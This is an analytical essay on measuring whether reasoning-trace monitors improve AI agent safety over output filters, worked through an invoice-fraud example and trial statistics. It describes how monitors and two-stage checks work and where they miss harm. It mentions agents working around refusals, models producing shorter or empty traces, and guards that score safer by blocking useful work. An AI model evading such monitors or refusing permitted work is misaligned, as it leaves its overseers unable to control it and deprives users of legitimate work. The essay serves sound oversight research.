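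A fair test compares the reasoning check with the same filter at a lower threshold, set so that it also stops another 999 honest payments. Suppose the filter then catches 90 frauds instead of 80. The reasoning check is better if it adds 16 catches and worse if it adds four, but in both cases it would look like an improvement over the unchanged filter. Nearly any extra check would, if only catches were counted. Even blocking one payment in 100 at random would catch one of the filter's misses in every 500,000 payments.

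A second check may also help only because it uses more computation. The company could instead give the filter the computation that a large model uses to read a long trace, for example by using a larger model for the summaries or by giving it time to reason about each one. If the stricter filter with more computation does equally well, the improvement came from the computation, not from the trace.

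It may be impossible to match both the false-alarm and computation budgets. For example, a lookup in the supplier register uses almost no computation, but it raises a false alarm every time a supplier really does change banks. In such cases, it is better to make two comparisons, one at equal false alarms and one at equal computation, than to pick the one that favours the new check. A check that does better in only one comparison may still be worth adding, depending on what false alarms and computation cost the company.

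All of this assumes that the harness stops a payment if either check flags it. Developers sometimes require both checks to flag an act before it is stopped. The slower stage of Claude Code's auto mode works this way, so it can't catch anything the quick stage missed. Compared with using the quick stage alone, adding it lets more harm through, and its only benefit is fewer false alarms for users. A product's advertised "second check" could therefore increase or reduce the harm that gets through, depending on how the checks are combined.

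### Weighing harms and costs

Counting frauds gives a £50 loss the same weight as a £50,000 one. Suppose 16 of the filter's 20 misses are payments of £1,000 and the other four are payments of £50,000. A check that catches the four large payments prevents £200,000 of loss, more than twelve times the £16,000 prevented by a check that catches the 16 small ones. The formula can account for severity if $c_{\text{missed}}$ is the share of missed harm that the new check catches, instead of the share of missed cases.

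A drawback of the weighting is that a few cases can decide the result. If the second check had missed one of the four large payments, its benefit would have fallen by a quarter. Many harms also have no invoice value, so someone has to decide how many deleted test files are as bad as one leaked customer record, and a different answer can change which check scores higher.

Once the company puts a value on harm, it can work out the most it should pay for each false alarm. Dividing the value of the harm each check prevents by the 999 wrongly stopped payments gives about £16 for the first check and £200 for the second. If an accountant on £30 an hour needs ten minutes per alarm, each alarm costs £5, and both checks look worthwhile. But false alarms also delay payments to suppliers. If late fees and annoyed suppliers bring the cost to £20 per alarm, the first check loses money and the second still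 saves a great deal.

At ten minutes per alarm, review also takes about 167 hours, roughly a month of one person's work. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) compare this work to computer security, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, miss critical ones, and report burnout in 71% of cases. They add that reviewers need expertise, for example to decide whether a bank's agent that turned down a client made a defensible judgement or discriminated. Tired reviewers also reduce $s$, possibly for the old filter's alarms as well as the new check's, and measuring the new check by itself would not reveal that loss.

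Some arrangements shift review work to the user. In the version of OpenAI's monitoring for outside customers, flagged cases don't routinely go to the company's own reviewers. Where the software supports it, the system can pause the conversation and give the user the information to review, according to NDTV Profit. A fair account of the work a second check requires would include the user's time.

Lost work can cost much more than review. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a likely violation of a critical security boundary pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. For a large training run, one ambiguous alarm could cost more than all 999 of the invoice company's alarms. Work can also stop because a safeguard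 breaks. Raj reports that Control Room denies every request to run a model when its own service is down, so each outage stops all the work that depends on it. Denying requests is probably the right choice for dangerous research, but the calculation should include the hours lost.

A check that must finish before each action also delays every action, including the harmless ones, and an agent may take hundreds in a task. OpenAI runs its training monitors in parallel with training, so that training doesn't wait for investigations to finish. This saves time but lowers $s$, since an action may take effect before anyone has a verdict on it. The invoice company can easily hold a payment for two minutes, but a programmer watching an agent work would tolerate far less delay.

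### The price of computation

OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that its expanded monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference (running a model, as opposed to adjusting its weights) that it monitors, though the figure varies substantially between workloads. The system covers reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and every use of Astra with tools. Activation classifiers run on every token the model produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more compute. These investigators examine the agent's actions, any available reasoning and the sequence of events.

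The 20% overhead is for the whole monitoring system, so it should not be treated as the overhead of a reasoning check alone. It is also a share of the monitored work only, so if half of a company's inference were monitored, the overhead would be 10% of the total. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that OpenAI did not disclose what share of its computing is monitored, although a spokesperson said that customers would not pay for the monitoring.

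Filters can be much cheaper. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which look for violations of its policies in what a model produces, once added 23% to computing costs. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic has brought this down to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and saving the expensive analysis for the small part that the light check flags. If the light check costs $a$, the expensive one costs $b$, and a share $e$ of the traffic goes on to the second, the average cost is

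$$a + e\,b$$

If, for illustration, the light check costs 0.5%, the expensive one costs 50%, and one case in 100 goes on to the second, the total is 1%. The expensive check never receives the cases the light one passes, so it can't catch what the light one misses. That is why a developer might tolerate many false alarms at the first stage, as OpenAI does with its probes. Sending on a random 5% of the passed cases as well, to estimate the misses, would add about 2.5 points, which is more than the original two-stage check costs, and bring the total to 3.5%.

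The 1% and 20% figures are for different tasks. *AI safety at the frontier* (2026), a digest of research papers, notes that recent probe-based systems from Anthropic and Google DeepMind both focus on misuse, meaning people seeking dangerous help from a model. Neither deals with a model that learns during training to evade its probes. A monitor that reconstructs what an agent did over several hours has more to read than a filter that judges one exchange, which must explain some of the difference between the two figures.

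Checking an agent's reasoning also requires storing it. Srikumar and Nguyen describe a bank whose agents take on new clients, and argue that storing and processing every model call, reasoning step and tool call would become impractical. The records are also spread across companies that don't share them. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend logging only some reasoning steps and tool calls, and monitoring high-stakes work, such as compliance checks on loans, more heavily than work such as summarising meetings.

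For the invoice agent, though, computation would probably be one of the smaller costs. If inference costs 5p per payment, a 20% overhead would add £1,000 across 100,000 payments, a fifth of the cost of the accountant's time on the false alarms.

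## What would prove the claim wrong?

The invoice company can now put a price on a reasoning check, but it also has to decide what result would persuade it to drop one. The claim that "reasoning checks add safety" doesn't help it decide. If the check stops one fraud in a year, a supporter can call that added safety, and if it stops none, the supporter can say it deterred the fraudsters.

The philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) thought that a scientific claim must be more open to refutation than this. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, his early work looked for a clear criterion to separate scientific theories from metaphysical or mythological claims. He chose falsifiability. The encyclopedia article *Falsifiability* (2018) explains the logic. If a hypothesis $H$ implies a prediction $O$, and $O$ turns out to be false, then $H$ is false. If $O$ turns out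 to be true, $H$ has passed one test but may still fail another. "A reasoning check will halve the fraud that gets past our output filter this year" is falsifiable because the company can count the frauds and may find that they haven't halved.

### Four claims that sound alike

People who say that reasoning checks add safety may mean any of four things, and each needs different evidence.

The catch claim is that a reasoning check sometimes catches harm the filter misses. One confirmed case would prove it, such as a payment whose summary passed the filter but whose reasoning trace included a changed account. The claim is almost impossible to refute as stated, because however many cases the check misses, it might catch the next one. The company can make the claim testable by choosing a set of cases in advance. If the check catches none of 300 frauds that the filter missed, its catch rate on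 frauds of that kind is probably below 1%.

The net-harm claim is that the check lowers total harm in a named deployment, compared with a named baseline. The baseline must be named because the check's added benefit depends on it. Total harm includes harm the check causes, such as leaving honest suppliers unpaid. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, describes this trade-off, in which stricter rules on a running agent reduce catastrophic risk but may block harmless edge cases.

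The reasoning claim is that the gain comes from reading the trace, not from the check running earlier, being able to block, or using more computation. The distinction may not matter to a company that only wants less fraud, but it should matter a lot to a developer deciding whether to keep its models' reasoning readable, since this is the only one of the four claims that bears directly on that decision.

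The durability claim is that the gain lasts as models change. Its logic is the opposite of the catch claim's, because one failure refutes it but no number of successes can prove it for every future model. The claim must therefore state which models it covers, such as the next two the company adopts. OpenAI found shorter and sometimes empty traces in Astra, which is a reason to doubt the claim but doesn't refute it.

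| Claim | What would refute it | What would leave it undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Catch claim: the check sometimes catches harm the filter misses | The check flags none of a large, agreed set of harms that the filter missed | The set is small, or nobody knows which harms the filter missed |
| Net-harm claim: the check lowers net harm in this deployment, against this baseline | The confidence interval for the fall in harm lies wholly below the smallest effect worth having | The interval contains both worthwhile and worthless effects |
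| Reasoning claim: the gain comes from reading the trace | The same check without the trace does as well, to within the smallest effect worth having | The check beats the filter, but nobody has run it without the trace |
| Durability claim: the gain lasts over a stated range of models | On a later model in that range, the gain is clearly below the smallest effect worth having | Testers have tried only one model, or have too little data on the later ones |

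A result can refute one claim without refuting another. If the check works as well without the trace, the company loses its justification for reading the agent's reasoning, but the check still reduces fraud and costs less to run.

### The smallest effect worth having

Two entries in the table depend on precise measurement, and all but the catch claim depend on a number the company has to choose. At £5 per false alarm and £1,000 for computation, the reasoning check costs about £6,000 for every 100,000 payments. If the average fraud costs £1,000, the check pays for itself when it prevents six of the 20 frauds that get past the filter. The version that prevents 16 easily covers its cost, but the version that prevents four costs more than it saves, even though it satisfies the catch claim.

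The company should decide how many frauds the check must prevent before it has any results, because small changes in the assumptions can change that number a lot. If late fees raise the cost of a false alarm to £20, the check has to prevent 21 frauds, which is more than the filter misses. The check could not then be worthwhile, so the company would not need to pay for a trial.

Suppose the threshold is six frauds prevented per 100,000 payments. The company makes 100,000 payments with the filter alone and another 100,000 with the reasoning check added, and it later learns of every fraud. Twenty frauds get through with the filter alone and 17 with the check added. If frauds are independent of one another, the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects compatible with the data, runs from about nine more frauds with the check to about fifteen fewer. The difference is not statistically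 significant because the interval includes zero. The interval also includes six fewer frauds, and even twelve fewer, so the trial is too small to conclude that the check makes no difference.

Suppose a trial ten times as large finds that 200 frauds get through without the check and 190 with it. The interval per 100,000 payments then runs from about three more frauds with the check to about five fewer. The difference is again not significant, but this result refutes the net-harm claim because the interval excludes six. If the large trial instead found 200 and 160, the difference would be significant, with an interval from about 0.3 to 7.7 fewer frauds. The check would probably be preventing some fraud, but possibly too little to justify its cost.

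In *Severe Testing*, the philosopher Deborah Mayo (2025) argues that data are evidence for a claim only to the extent that the claim has passed a severe test, one that would probably have exposed it as false if it were false. Her account explains why the two negative results differ so much. The claim here is that the check prevents fewer than six frauds per 100,000 payments. If it prevented six, the small trial would have had only about a two-in-three chance of showing a gap bigger than the three it found, so its result is weak evidence for the claim. The large trial would have shown a bigger gap than it did more than 99 times in 100, so its result is strong evidence.

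Severity also limits how much a positive result can support. In Mayo's example, a sample of water temperatures averages 152 degrees, with a standard error of one degree. That is good evidence that the true average is above 150 (severity 0.98) and reasonable evidence that it is above 151 (0.84), but poor evidence that it is above 153 (0.16). Similarly, a vendor with a statistically significant result has evidence that its check has some effect, but that effect may be much smaller than the headline figure.

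### What to blame when a prediction fails

Suppose the large trial excludes six and the company wants to remove the check. A supporter can reply that the monitor ran on too small a model, or that the harness had cut off the end of every trace. This is an instance of a problem that philosophers name after the French physicist Pierre Duhem and the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine. A hypothesis implies a prediction only with the help of auxiliary assumptions $A$, so a failed prediction shows only that something in the combination is false:

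$$(H \land A) \Rightarrow O, \qquad \neg O \Rightarrow (\neg H \lor \neg A)$$

For the invoice company, $H$ is the claim that reading the trace prevents at least six frauds per 100,000 payments. $A$ includes the assumptions that the monitor received whole traces, that its model could understand them, that blocked payments stayed blocked, and that the accountants classified the frauds correctly. We can't tell by logic alone which of these failed.

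But people can often find out what caused a failure. Mayo's *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018) points out that strep tests are quite reliable even though a sore throat has many causes. The company could similarly send through 50 invented payments whose traces contain open admissions of fraud. If the monitor flags 49 of them, its supporter can't plausibly blame missing traces or broken alerts for its misses in the trial. An accountant could also read the traces of the frauds it missed. If they contain nothing suspicious, a better monitor probably wouldn't help. If they contain obvious evidence, the monitor was at fault, and a better one might still show that the idea works.

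Whether bad implementation excuses a poor result depends on the claim. The net-harm claim is about the check the company installed, so a botched installation counts against the check. The reasoning claim is about what the trace contributes, so the company can fairly exclude a week when the harness delivered no traces, provided it also excludes that week's successes.

### How to protect the claim from refutation

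People can test a falsifiable claim in ways that are unlikely to refute it. Mayo therefore applies Popper's question to inquiries rather than theories, and asks whether the test put the claim at serious risk of being refuted. Testers can easily avoid that risk in several ways.

One mistake is to count every block as a harm averted. In the invoice example, the reasoning check blocks 80 fraudulent payments and 999 legitimate ones, so a dashboard would show 1,079 blocked payments. It would show the same number whether the check had added 16 catches to the filter's or only four, and more false alarms would make the check look better. Mavračić, in *Governing AI that actually listens*, imagines a safeguard in an insulin device that stops a risky dose at 2 a.m. and alerts a clinician. If the log counted every stopped dose as a success, withholding insulin that patients needed could improve the device's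 record. An accurate count requires finding out what the blocked actions would have done, for example by calling the suppliers behind a random sample of blocked payments.

A weak baseline also makes a check look more useful than it is. If the check is compared with an agent that has no safeguards, it gets credit for all 80 frauds it catches, including those the output filter would have stopped. Mayo's swan example shows why such an easy comparison is so uninformative. One white swan refutes "all swans are black", so it favours "90% of swans are white" over that claim as strongly as possible, but it is hardly evidence that the figure is 90%. Similarly, outperforming an unprotected agent is poor evidence that a check adds anything to an agent that already has a filter.

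Developers can also run many comparisons and publish only the best. If a check has no effect and a developer runs 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant. A reader who learns only about the successful comparison has no way to discount it.

Finally, a supporter can blame every miss on poor implementation. Each explanation may be reasonable on its own, but if "a properly implemented check" comes to mean one that would have caught the fraud, the claim is true by definition and the company can no longer learn anything from it about the product it might buy. The company can prevent this by committing, before the trial, to one version of the check and a short list of faults that would void a result.

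### Two published claims as predictions

Cao, Chang and colleagues at Snap (2026) call filtering after generation "inherently fragile" in *The Auton Agentic AI Framework*, which proposes a standard way to specify and run agents. They are criticising a separate module that compares each action an agent generates with a set of rules, which is an action gate rather than a filter on text. They object that the module's designers must foresee every possible violation, which gets harder as the number of possible actions grows.

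Their alternative is to apply the rules while the model is still writing the action. The software gives zero probability to any token that would lead to a forbidden action, so the agent never proposes one. If $\pi_{\text{raw}}(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the agent would choose action $a$ in state $s$, and $C$ is the set of actions that satisfy the rules, the constrained agent chooses a permitted action with probability

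$$\pi_{\text{safe}}(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_{\text{raw}}(a \mid s)}{\sum_{x \in C} \pi_{\text{raw}}(x \mid s)}$$

Suppose the invoice agent would pay the old account 60% of the time, pay the new account 30% of the time, and ask the supplier 10% of the time. If the rules forbid payment to the new account, the constrained agent pays the old account with probability 60/70, or 86%, and asks the supplier with probability 14%. A gate that rejects the forbidden payment each time and has the agent choose again with the original probabilities gives the same result. If nobody foresaw a changed account and wrote a rule for it, both designs pay the new account 30% of the time.

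Differences could still arise in practice, because an agent may respond to a refusal by looking for a way around it, whereas a constrained agent never receives a refusal. A testable version of the claim is that, given the same rules and tasks, constrained agents will carry out at least, say, five fewer prohibited actions per 1,000 tasks than agents whose finished actions pass through a gate. An interval estimate of the reduction that lay entirely below five would refute it. Cao and colleagues report no experiments. Even a clear success would not show whether reasoning checks add safety, because their rules apply only to actions.

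The rules, as defined, also judge one action at a time, so they would miss an invoice split into payments below the approval limit. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) focuses on this problem. Reading a database and sending an email may each be harmless, but an agent that reads confidential data and then emails an outsider may have leaked it. The paper proposes rules that take the agent's earlier steps into account. It is explicitly conceptual and has no experimental results, and its example needs a gate that remembers earlier actions rather than a monitor that reads the reasoning trace.

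*Think Before You Act* makes a claim that can at least be tested. The paper presents runtime governance, the enforcement of rules while an agent is working, as a kind of self-control. Its software puts written rules into the agent's instructions, and the agent must reason through them before each consequential action, then proceed, correct itself or ask a human. The paper claims that building governance into the reasoning, instead of enforcing it from outside, "produces more consistent, explainable, and robust compliance behavior". For a fixed set of rules, the testable prediction is that an agent instructed this way will break them less often than the same agent behind an external gate, by at least a stated margin.

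The test used four scenarios in a supermarket supply chain, with ten differently worded runs of each. The agents made the correct decision in 38 of the 40 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 83% to 99%, even if the runs were independent. More importantly, the test had no external gate for comparison. The paper's baseline, an agent without governance, was used only to measure the delay that governance added, which averaged 0.65 seconds per action.

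The two errors are a problem for the claim. One involved a $45,000 order, where the rules required human approval above $10,000, and the other involved a supplier missing from the verified register. A fixed rule could handle the first by comparing two numbers and the second with a lookup, so an external gate would probably have scored at least as well. The paper attributes both errors to ambiguous wording in the input, and adds that the agent had found the right rules but reasoned its way to the wrong conclusion. Real requests are often ambiguous too, so a company would have to count such errors.

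The best argument for governance inside the reasoning is that an agent that understands a rule's purpose can apply it to cases the rule's author didn't foresee. The paper's example is the unverified supplier, but a written rule already covered that case: agents could contact only suppliers in the register. A proper test would use harmful actions that no written rule covers and compare how often the agent and the gate each let them through. The paper recommends adding a fixed enforcement layer where a company needs certainty.

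Much of the wider advocacy for runtime governance supports action gates. For example, the Cloud Security Alliance's *From Guardrails to Governance* proposes a layer between an agent's reasoning and its tools that would control which tools, operations and parameters the agent may use. This layer doesn't need the reasoning trace, so evidence that it works would neither support nor refute the claim that checking reasoning adds safety.

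### Who has to prove it?

An article from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditing and governance, gives the precautionary case for acting before the evidence is complete. In its example, an employee asks an AI assistant to summarise a sensitive transaction, and the answer draws on documents that the employee isn't cleared to read. A log helps the investigation afterwards, but the employee has already read the answer. If a harm is serious and irreversible, waiting for the results of a trial means accepting the harm that occurs during it.

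The check costs the invoice company about £6,000 and, if it works, prevents 16 frauds worth £16,000 in total. It is therefore worth installing if the company thinks it has at least a 37.5% chance of working. If it would instead prevent four frauds of £50,000 each, a 3% chance is enough. So even a doubtful check can be worth installing when the harms it might prevent are very large.

The weakness of this argument is that it supports almost any safeguard. With enough at stake, a 3% chance would also justify a second filter or a phone call to every supplier. The company can't afford them all, so it needs evidence to choose between them. An unproven check can also do damage. ISACA's article concedes that an overly aggressive layer makes a system less useful and reduces users' trust in it, and that the layer becomes a new point of failure if nobody has decided what happens when it malfunctions.

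Brown (2026), in *Runtime Guardrails Are Only as Good as They Are Effective*, argues against relying on a check that nobody has tested. Knowing that a system's architecture includes a guardrail isn't evidence that the guardrail works. Brown discusses a system from Sahara Labs AI that produces cryptographic proof that a particular guardrail ran. Its designers acknowledge that the guardrail could still have made a mistake. Brown wants developers to specify the required behaviour precisely enough to test, define the conditions in which the agent will work, try to defeat the check, and produce evidence that somebody with no stake in the outcome can interpret. He runs a company that sells independent assurance of AI systems and admits to a bias, but that doesn't affect the distinction between having a guardrail and having evidence that it works.

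The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because one is mainly discussing what to install and the other what to believe. Mayo likewise separates what the data show from what to do next. The company can reasonably install an unproven check that is cheap and easy to remove, but before telling its insurer that the check reduces fraud, it has to show that the check passed a test it could have failed. Mavračić's assurance that the technology "already exists" doesn't meet that standard, because a check can exist without reducing harm.

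The company needs the strongest evidence if it wants to loosen the output filter and rely on the reasoning check instead. If the check turns out to be useless, the company has wasted £6,000, and if it has also loosened the filter, it may lose more to fraud than before it bought the check. A sensible compromise is to install the check with the filter unchanged, write down the threshold of six frauds and a review date, and remove the check if the evidence by then rules out six.

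## How should a fair comparison be designed?

The invoice company has installed its reasoning check, left the output filter unchanged, and decided that the check must prevent at least six frauds per 100,000 payments. To find out by the review date whether the check falls short of that target, the company should run it and the alternatives at the same time, on the same kind of payments, and count the frauds that get through under each. Comparing this year's fraud with last year's would be a poor test, because the fraudsters, the suppliers and perhaps the agent's model will have changed in between.

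### Five arms

An arm of a trial is a group of cases that get the same treatment. Here the cases are payments and the treatment is a set of checks. The trial has five arms:

1. The output filter alone, which reads the agent's summary of each payment, as it does now.
2. A stricter filter, which reads the same summary but has a lower threshold and uses as much computation as the reasoning check.
3. The filter plus an action gate that compares the account with the supplier register.
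4. The filter plus the reasoning check, which reads the trace and the proposed payment.
5. The filter plus the same reasoning check with the trace withheld, or with a trace from another payment in its place.

Comparisons between reasoning checks and filters usually fail to separate the effects of timing, information, power to intervene and computation. This trial holds timing and power to intervene constant. In every arm, the checks run after the agent proposes a payment and before the bank receives it, and any check can hold the payment for an accountant. The agent always gets the same message about a held payment, "This payment is on hold", because a more helpful message in one arm could by itself improve the agent's behaviour.

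| Comparison | Difference it isolates |
|---|---|
| Filter alone and stricter filter | Computation, along with the extra false alarms that the stricter filter raises |
| Stricter filter and filter plus action gate | Information about the action (the gate uses less computation, so computation can't explain a win for the gate) |
| Reasoning check with and without the real trace | Information in the trace |
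| Filter before payment and filter after payment (needs an extra arm) | Timing |
| Reasoning check that holds payments and one that only logs them (needs an extra arm) | Power to intervene |

The company's buying decision depends mostly on a comparison that isn't in the table, between the reasoning check and the stricter filter. Because the two differ in several ways, this comparison wouldn't explain why one did better, but it would show which is the better use of the same money.

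The company also has to decide which text to treat as the trace. Li and colleagues distinguish the raw trace from a provider's summary of it and from the explanation that users see. A summary may leave out the hedging and self-correction that a monitor needs, and may make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. If the company can get only summaries from its model provider, its trial will measure the value of checking summaries rather than raw traces.

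### Taking the trace away

Withholding the trace is simple, but it also reduces how much the monitor reads and computes, and a monitor set up to receive a trace may flag more or fewer payments without one. Substituting a trace of similar length from another payment keeps the amount of reading about the same. If the substitute names a different supplier, though, the monitor may flag the mismatch. The company can reduce that problem by using a trace from an earlier, honest payment to the same supplier.

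Both versions are worth running, each with its own threshold, because they have different flaws. If the check does better with the real trace than with either version, the trace probably contains useful evidence. If the check does just as well without the real trace, the benefit came from somewhere else.

An experiment on a different kind of guard shows why this control matters. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested guards that predict the consequences of an agent's next action and block it if they look dangerous. On a set of digital work tasks, an agent built on the model Qwen3.5-27B scored 76.8 out of 100 for staying within its permitted tools and data without the guard, and 85.1 with it. A trial with only these two arms would suggest that the predictions had helped. But the score rose to 88.6 when the researchers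 replaced the predictions with irrelevant text, and inverting the predictions gave the highest score, 90.1.

Differences in task completion explain much of this. The agent scored 82.4 for completion with the normal guard, about 72 with irrelevant text and 13.7 with inverted predictions. An agent that completes almost no tasks has few opportunities to break a rule, so ranking by safety alone would put the inverted guard first.

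Zhao and colleagues changed the text the guard produced, whereas the invoice trial changes the text the check reads. Their result therefore shows that a guard can improve a safety score even when the text it produces is worthless, but not that traces are useless. Tasks with a blocking guard also used about 850,000 tokens each, 6.3 times the 135,000 used without a guard, and the study had no arm that used as many tokens on a simpler safeguard.

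### Assignment and thresholds

The company should assign payments to arms at random. If managers chose which payments got the reasoning check, they would probably choose the risky ones, and the check might appear to cause fraud. Random assignment makes the arms alike on average, including in ways nobody has thought to measure.

Assigning each payment separately would create another problem. A fraudster whose invoice is stopped may resubmit it the next day, and the second attempt could land in an arm with weaker checks. The fraud would then count against the weaker arm, even though it was resubmitted because the stronger arm had stopped it. Assigning suppliers instead, so that all of a supplier's invoices stay in one arm, mostly avoids this.

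The arms also need matching false-alarm rates, except for the filter-only arm, which keeps its old threshold because it represents what the company has now. Suppose the company will tolerate wrongly stopping 1% of honest payments beyond those the present filter stops. It sets the thresholds of the stricter filter and both versions of the reasoning check to produce that rate. The register gate has no threshold, because an account either matches or doesn't. If the gate stops 0.3% of honest payments, the company can make the filter in that arm slightly stricter so that it stops another 0.7%.

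The company should set the thresholds on old payments and not change them afterward. Moving a threshold after seeing the results would let the company fit the check to the frauds it missed. On 20,000 honest payments, a 1% rate produces about 200 false alarms, which is only enough to estimate the true rate as roughly 0.9% to 1.1%. The final results should therefore include each arm's actual false-alarm rate.

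The company must test the checks on fraud schemes it kept entirely out of the tuning set, preferably using payments from a later period. Holding back old payments at random isn't enough, because one fraudster may have sent ten nearly identical invoices. If seven of them were used to tune a check, catching the other three would show little about how it performs on a new scheme. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) lists this among the basic requirements of a safety test: passing has to be evidence of a general property, not of having learned to pass.

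### Deciding which payments were fraudulent

Graders must decide which payments were fraudulent without using the agent's reasoning trace. If a grader reads "the bank details have changed" in the trace and labels the payment a fraud, and the reasoning check flags the payment because of the same sentence, the check will be scored as correct even if the supplier really had changed banks. Graders should instead use evidence from outside the agent, such as a call to the supplier on a number that was on file before the invoice arrived.

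Graders shouldn't know which arm a payment was in or whether a check had stopped it. A grader who believes in the reasoning check might unintentionally favor it in borderline cases. Two graders should label each disputed case independently, because experts often disagree and published test suites contain labelling errors.

The company must also look equally hard for fraud in every arm. If accountants investigate only the payments that a check flagged, they will find the most fraud in the arm with the most flags and almost none of the fraud that every check missed. They should therefore audit a random sample of the payments that went through in each arm. The company should also wait long enough for unpaid suppliers to complain.

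Knowing the outcome can influence a monitor's judgment of the reasoning. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to find reasoning errors in 237 AI-written solutions to hard physics problems. When the models also received the correct answer, their balanced accuracy (the average of their catch rate and the share of sound solutions they passed) rose from 0.64 to 0.80. But there was no evidence of improvement on solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, so the higher score doesn't show that the models became better at checking reasoning.

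Yeadon and colleagues then left the faulty solutions unchanged but told the monitors that each solution's wrong answer was correct. The share flagged fell by 66 percentage points. When sound solutions were paired with a false "correct" answer, the share flagged rose by 58 points, and in most of the newly flagged cases the monitor reported a mistake in the middle of the reasoning. The monitors were relying heavily on whether a solution's answer matched the one they had been given as correct.

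A test on old payments could go wrong in the same way. If the stored record includes the supplier's later complaint, a monitor can identify the fraud from the complaint without using the trace. The company has to cut each record off at the moment the agent proposed the payment.

### Replay and live trials

The cheapest way to run the comparison is a replay, in which the company runs every check on stored records of past payments. Nobody loses money, and every check runs on the same cases, so none can do better just because it received easier frauds. Replay is also the only option for an incident that has already happened, such as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

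Suppose the company has 100 past frauds that got past its filter, and it runs the reasoning check on each of them with and without the real trace:

| | Caught without the trace | Missed without the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Caught with the trace | 60 | 14 |
| Missed with the trace | 4 | 22 |

The check catches 74 frauds with the trace and 64 without it. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, ignores the 82 frauds on which the two versions agree. It considers only the 18 on which they disagree. If the trace made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 is

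$$p = 2\sum_{k=14}^{18}\binom{18}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{18} \approx 0.03$$

If the same catch rates had come from two separate groups of 100 frauds, the p-value would have been about 0.13, and the company couldn't have ruled out chance. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), which compares ways of correcting formal specifications written by AI, describes the test as a check of whether a method fixes more cases than it breaks. In its example of 20 cases, one method fixes eight and breaks one, and the other 11 don't affect the result.

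McNemar's test is less useful for comparing the filter alone with the filter plus a reasoning check. If an alarm from either the filter or the check is enough to stop a payment, the combination catches every fraud the filter catches, so the two can differ only on frauds that the combination catches and the filter misses. It is fairer to use the test to compare two methods that can each catch frauds the other misses, such as the reasoning check and the stricter filter.

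Replaying recorded runs can't show what the agent would have done after a block. The record contains only what the agent did when the payment went through, and a refusal can make its next action better or worse. The agent also wrote the recorded reasoning when no check was reading it, and it might write differently when one is.

Zhao and colleagues found a gap of this kind in agents carrying out tasks. In one condition, their software tried each proposed action in a sandbox and based its feedback on the result. With accurate information about each step, the agent still broke rules later in its tasks and scored 84.7 for safety, slightly below its score with ordinary predictions.

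A live trial, in which the checks operate while the agent works, captures these reactions, as well as the effects of deterrence and accountants' fatigue. But each payment can go through only one arm, so the company can't make paired comparisons and needs many more payments.

One compromise is to test the agent in a simulated company with a pretend bank. A fresh copy of the agent in each arm can receive the same invoices and react to a block without anyone losing money. *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (2026) pairs live runs by task and seed, the number that sets a model's random choices, and applies McNemar's test to the pairs. These pairs are less closely matched than those in a replay, because two runs can diverge completely after their first difference.

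A single run per case may also be unrepresentative. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the same harmful requests under 20 different random settings. A single run matched the majority result 92.5% of the time, and three runs raised this to 95%. If the invoice agent falls for a fraud in one run out of three, one run in which it avoids the fraud can't show whether the check helped or the agent was lucky.

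### How many payments?

For a live trial with separate groups of payments, the number needed in each arm is approximately

$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the rates of harm in the two arms. The $z$ terms come from the normal distribution. They are 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level and 0.84 for 80% power, which means that a real effect of the stated size has a four-in-five chance of producing a significant result. To detect a fall from 1% to 0.5%, each arm needs about 4,700 runs.

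| Harm without the check | Harm with the check | Runs per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 430 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 47,000 |
| 0.02% | 0.01% | 235,000 |
| 0.02% | 0.014% | 740,000 |

For rare harms, a trial needs about 47 harmful cases in the arm without the check to detect that the check halves the rate of harm, however long it takes to collect them. The last row shows the invoice company's case, a fall from 20 to 14 frauds per 100,000 payments. A trial with five arms would need 3.7 million payments to detect that fall.

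Observing no harm only limits how high the harm rate is likely to be. If harm occurs at rate $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. For 3,000 runs, this chance is 5% when $p$ is about 0.1%, so a record with no harm is still compatible with one harmful run in a thousand. Kaur traces the calculation to work by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in 1983. With its filter alone, the invoice company would have a 55% chance of seeing no fraud in 3,000 payments.

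Kaur also calculates how far a clean result should change someone's mind. Small tests can be informative about common harms but are almost useless for rare ones. Suppose the harm rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, and a test of 520 prompts finds no harm. That result is 0.77 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one, so it barely favours the lower rate. If the rates were 1% and 0.5%, the same result would favour the lower rate by nearly fourteen to one.

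Published tests of agents often have too few runs to detect small differences. *Mind the GAP* (2026) tested whether models that refuse harmful requests in text also refuse to act on them. It had about 252 runs per model in each condition, too few to reliably detect differences smaller than 10 to 13 percentage points.

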